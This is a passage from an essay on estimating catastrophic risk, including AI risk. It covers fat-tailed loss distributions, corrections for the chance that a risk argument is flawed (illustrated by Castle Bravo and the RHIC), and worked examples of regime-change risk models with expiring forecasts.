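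When k is 1 or more, the formula gives no finite average. However much data an analyst collects, one new extreme can still substantially change the average loss. But an epidemic cannot kill more people than are alive, so the true average must be finite. Cirillo and Taleb included this limit in their calculation and estimated an average of 7 million deaths per epidemic, well above the recorded average of 4.9 million.

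Their estimate of k rests on only about 25 epidemics and has a standard error of 0.52, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 2.6. That range includes values for which the formula has a finite average. Even a k of 0.6 is higher than any in the table above, so the evidence for a heavy tail is much stronger than the evidence for its exact shape. The inverse relation between frequency and severity among the catastrophes since 1500 corresponds to a k of 1.

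*On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) concludes that nobody should forecast fat-tailed harms with a single number. One reason is that when a harm spreads, a small error in its estimated growth rate can become a large error in the forecast. Suppose an infection, or a program that copies itself, grows at a continuously compounded rate of 100% a week. After ten weeks, one case has become about 22,000. If the growth rate is 20% higher, the total is about 163,000, and if it is 20% lower, about 3,000. These errors do not cancel out, because the average of the two totals is nearly four times the original forecast.

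Taleb and colleagues also object to yes-or-no forecasts, such as the probability that an event kills more than a million people. Suppose two kinds of disaster each have a 1% chance of exceeding a million deaths. For the first, the chance of exceeding x deaths falls in proportion to 1/x², and the average disaster above a million kills two million people. For the second, the chance falls in proportion to 1/x^1.1, and the average is 11 million. A 1% forecast is correct for both but misses most of the difference in expected deaths.

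This led to a dispute with Tetlock, whose tournaments score yes-or-no forecasts. Tetlock and his co-authors challenged Taleb to publish the results of his own strategies for protecting investors against extreme losses. *The Probability Conflation* (2023), written from Taleb's side, replied that one investment record is irrelevant to a mathematical claim about what yes-or-no forecasts leave out.

The mathematical claim is correct, but forecasters can describe the shape of a tail with a series of yes-or-no forecasts, giving the probability that harm passes each of several levels, as AIRO does. If a forecaster thinks that passing ten million deaths is a tenth as likely as passing one million, the probability of passing x deaths falls in proportion to 1/x over that range. If passing ten million is only a hundredth as likely, it falls in proportion to 1/x². However, nobody can check the forecasts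 for the highest levels against outcomes.

The shape of the tail also determines whether insurers can bear the losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that losses from AI agents could become heavy-tailed if companies make little effort to control extreme risks. Insurers usually become safer by selling more policies, because few customers have a bad year at the same time. But when one loss can exceed all the premiums combined, each extra policy can increase the risk of ruin by more than its premium reduces it.

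Even a tail that fits past data well describes only the conditions that produced those data. Taleb and colleagues say that past intervals between pandemics are a poor guide to current risk because global travel has changed how diseases spread. A heavier tail would allow for larger losses of the same kind, but it would not show how much more often they occur in a new regime.

### When the argument is likelier to fail than the estimate

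Some risk assessments arrive at extremely small probabilities. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure assumes the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The possibility of a flaw then contributes one in a million to the reader's estimate. That is nearly all of the estimate, which is about a thousand times the report's.

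A flaw rate of one in a thousand is at the low end of an estimate that Ord and colleagues cite. By that estimate, journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received the scrutiny that leading journals attract. Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in a theory, in the model that applies it to a particular case, and in the calculations. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield four to eight megatons. They understood the physics, but the test yielded 15 megatons because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

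Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened, physicists considered whether it might create a hypothetical form of matter that would consume the Earth. They put the risk at less than two in a billion for each year of operation, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument had about a 0.3% chance of containing an error, more than a million times the risk they had calculated.

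The argument was flawed because it relied partly on the fact that similar natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth, and nobody would be here to notice if they had. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected the error after the collider had been running for five years. Their new estimate of the risk was less than one in a trillion, so the error did not matter, but nobody could have known that before the correction.

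*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist who had studied the Large Hadron Collider spoke of an even smaller probability of disaster, below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of a flaw in the reasoning would be at least 10³¹ times as large as that probability.

Scientists can make estimates of rare, extreme events more trustworthy by supporting them with independent arguments. The main study of whether the Large Hadron Collider could create dangerous black holes argued that they would evaporate, that stable ones would probably keep an electric charge that made them easier to rule out, and that any that threatened the Earth would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see. The later arguments still offer protection if the first fails, but much less if all three share a mistaken assumption.

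The correction raises the estimate only because the estimate starts so low. When an argument concludes that catastrophe is almost certain, the possibility of a flaw lowers the estimate. If an argument gives a 99% chance of catastrophe, a reader who thinks it has a 20% chance of being wrong, and who would put the risk at 5% if it were, should arrive at about 80%.

A small chance that the argument behind an estimate is wrong makes almost no difference to an estimated risk of 10%. But AI forecasters have no tested theory to rely on, so their chance of error is not small. If that chance is one in ten instead of one in a thousand, the correction for it can be larger than the original estimate even for risks of a few tenths of a per cent.

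### Allowing for a new regime

A change of regime is one way for an argument to fail, so the same formula applies. Suppose the record suggests an annual risk of 0.1%. A forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the world is already in a new regime, where the annual risk is 5%. The overall risk is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%

About 85% of this risk comes from the new regime, although the forecaster thinks that regime is unlikely. The table shows how the total risk changes with the other inputs when the old regime's risk stays at 0.1%.

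| Chance of the new regime | Annual risk in the new regime | Overall annual risk | Share from the new regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.14% | 36% |
| 10% | 5% | 0.59% | 85% |
| 10% | 20% | 2.1% | 96% |
| 2% | 5% | 0.20% | 51% |
| 30% | 5% | 1.6% | 96% |

These inputs are invented, but they show where better information would help most. If further study of the record halved the estimated risk under the old regime to 0.05%, the overall estimate would fall only from 0.59% to about 0.55%. If experiments halved the estimated risk under the new regime, the overall estimate would fall to 0.34%.

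Years without a catastrophe also lower the estimated risk less than one might expect. After ten such years, the chance that the world had been in the new regime all along would fall from 10% to about 6%, and the overall annual risk to about 0.41%. In the meantime, more capable systems could easily make a transition more likely.

A warning sign could change the estimate much faster. In the earlier example of an unreliable change-point alarm, about 23% of alarms were real. If an alarm raised the chance of the new regime from 10% to 23%, the overall risk would about double, to 1.2%. But AI progress can accelerate without bringing a more dangerous regime, so the right adjustment might be smaller.

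If the world stays in whichever regime it is in now, compounding the 0.59% average annual risk overstates the risk over longer periods, because the years are not independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is about 1% in the old regime and 40% in the new one, which gives 4.9% overall. Compounding the average gives 5.7%.

*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) suggests a more direct connection between tipping points and tails. Some quantity, such as the computing power used in training or the intensity of attacks, varies at random. It causes no loss until it crosses a critical value, when the system jumps to a harmful state. If losses become enormous right at that value, the probability of an extreme loss nearly equals the probability of crossing it, so monitoring that one quantity might be enough to estimate the risk.

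Perrier does not test this theory on AI data or specify which quantity to monitor. Perrier's main example also violates the assumption, because the system's distance from its safe state grows with the square root of the distance past the critical value. Losses therefore start small and become extreme only far beyond that value, so the probability of crossing it would overstate the probability of an extreme loss.

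### Reporting an estimate that can expire

The average estimate of 0.59% is about six times too high if the old regime still applies and about eight times too low if the new one has begun. A forecaster who publishes only the average omits the separate estimates for each regime, which would help someone plan.

Suppose a measure costs $10 billion a year and would halve the risk of a disaster costing $1 trillion. At an average annual risk of 0.59%, it would prevent about $3 billion in expected losses a year, so a government that compared this benefit with the cost would reject it. The measure would prevent only $0.5 billion a year in the old regime, but $25 billion in the new one. The government could do better by preparing the measure now and starting it when there is good evidence of a transition. This plan makes sense if the new regime's annual risk is above 2%, preparation is cheap, and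 the evidence would arrive in time.

A $500 million measure that halved the overall risk would be worthwhile even without such evidence, because the reduction would be worth between $0.7 billion and $10 billion a year if the new regime's risk is anywhere from 0.5% to 20%.

A useful report on such a risk could take the following form, again with invented figures:

- While AI agents still need expert help with long cyberattacks, the annual risk is about 0.1%.
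- If agents can carry out such attacks alone, the annual risk is about 5%, with a plausible range from 0.5% to 20%.
- The chance that some agents can already do so is 10%.
- These figures expire after six months, or as soon as an independent tester reports an agent that completes such an attack against active defenders.

The expiry condition should be observable by people outside the developer and based on the assumption most likely to fail. For example, a report that relied on the laboratory trial of novice biologists could expire once a newer model reliably gave the right DNA sequences, which the models in the trial often got wrong. This would not require a second trial showing that beginners had become more dangerous.

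*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) notes that nuclear regulators require operators to keep auditing the assumptions behind a safety case and to analyse uncertainty explicitly rather than give only a single estimate. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, propose a similar approach for AI, in which assessors place each risk in a broad band, such as one spanning a factor of ten, and write down the assumptions behind that choice. A failed assumption can invalidate a whole assessment, and readers cannot notice the failure if nobody wrote the assumption down.

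The comparison with nuclear power has limits. Jackson and colleagues point out that the classic methods rely on engineers identifying in advance most of the ways a system can fail, which they can do much better for a reactor than for a general-purpose AI system. Jackson and colleagues want institutions that keep risk models up to date. Without such an institution, people may go on citing a figure after its expiry date.

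### Whether invented inputs can justify anything

Anyone can make the overall risk look alarming by inventing a dangerous enough regime. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that even a tiny probability can justify almost any policy if the possible loss is large enough. Philosophers call the problem *Pascal's mugging*, after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money and promises an enormous but extremely unlikely reward in return.

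Ord and colleagues consider the objection that their argument might seem to forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so will not somehow destroy the world. They reply that, without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. This reply does not carry over to AI, where people have proposed mechanisms on both sides. Releasing a model might help attackers, and restricting it might deprive defenders of a tool they need. A forecaster who allows for unknown dangers in one policy has to allow for them in the alternative too.

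*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) instead replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny. It adds that the Challenger engineers also had no large statistical trials to rely on, so the lack of objective probabilities for AI is a difference of degree. The first point answers the worst form of the objection, because a 5% risk deserves attention even if the potential loss is finite. But critics doubt those claimed probabilities, and the Challenger engineers at least knew the direction of the risk.

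Taleb and colleagues demand evidence of safety only for harms that can multiply through a whole system, as an epidemic can, and they accept that people also make frivolous claims about risk. An engineered virus or a program that spreads between networks would need such evidence, while a chatbot that gives one customer bad financial advice would not. The rule identifies which risks need precaution but not how much to spend on it.

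Forecasters should also include a safer regime, in which AI helps defenders so much that the risk disappears, if one is plausible. A critic might say that such a regime is just as easy to invent as a dangerous one, but including it would make little difference to the estimate. Suppose there is a 10% chance of the dangerous regime, a 10% chance of a regime with no risk at all, and an 80% chance of the old one. The overall risk is 0.58%, almost the same as before, because a risk of 0.1% can fall by at most 0.1 percentage points but can rise by far more. This asymmetry is real, but it also makes the method easy to abuse.

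A fair safeguard is to require anyone who proposes a new regime to describe how it would cause harm, what people would observe if it had begun, and what evidence would lower its probability. The probabilities of all the regimes must also add up to 100%, so nobody can keep adding dangers without taking probability from something else. A sceptic who gives the new regime a 1% chance and an annual risk of 1% gets an overall annual risk of 0.11%, barely above the historical rate. The sceptic and the forecaster who arrived at 0.59% agree about the historical record, so only evidence about the new regime could bring their estimates together.
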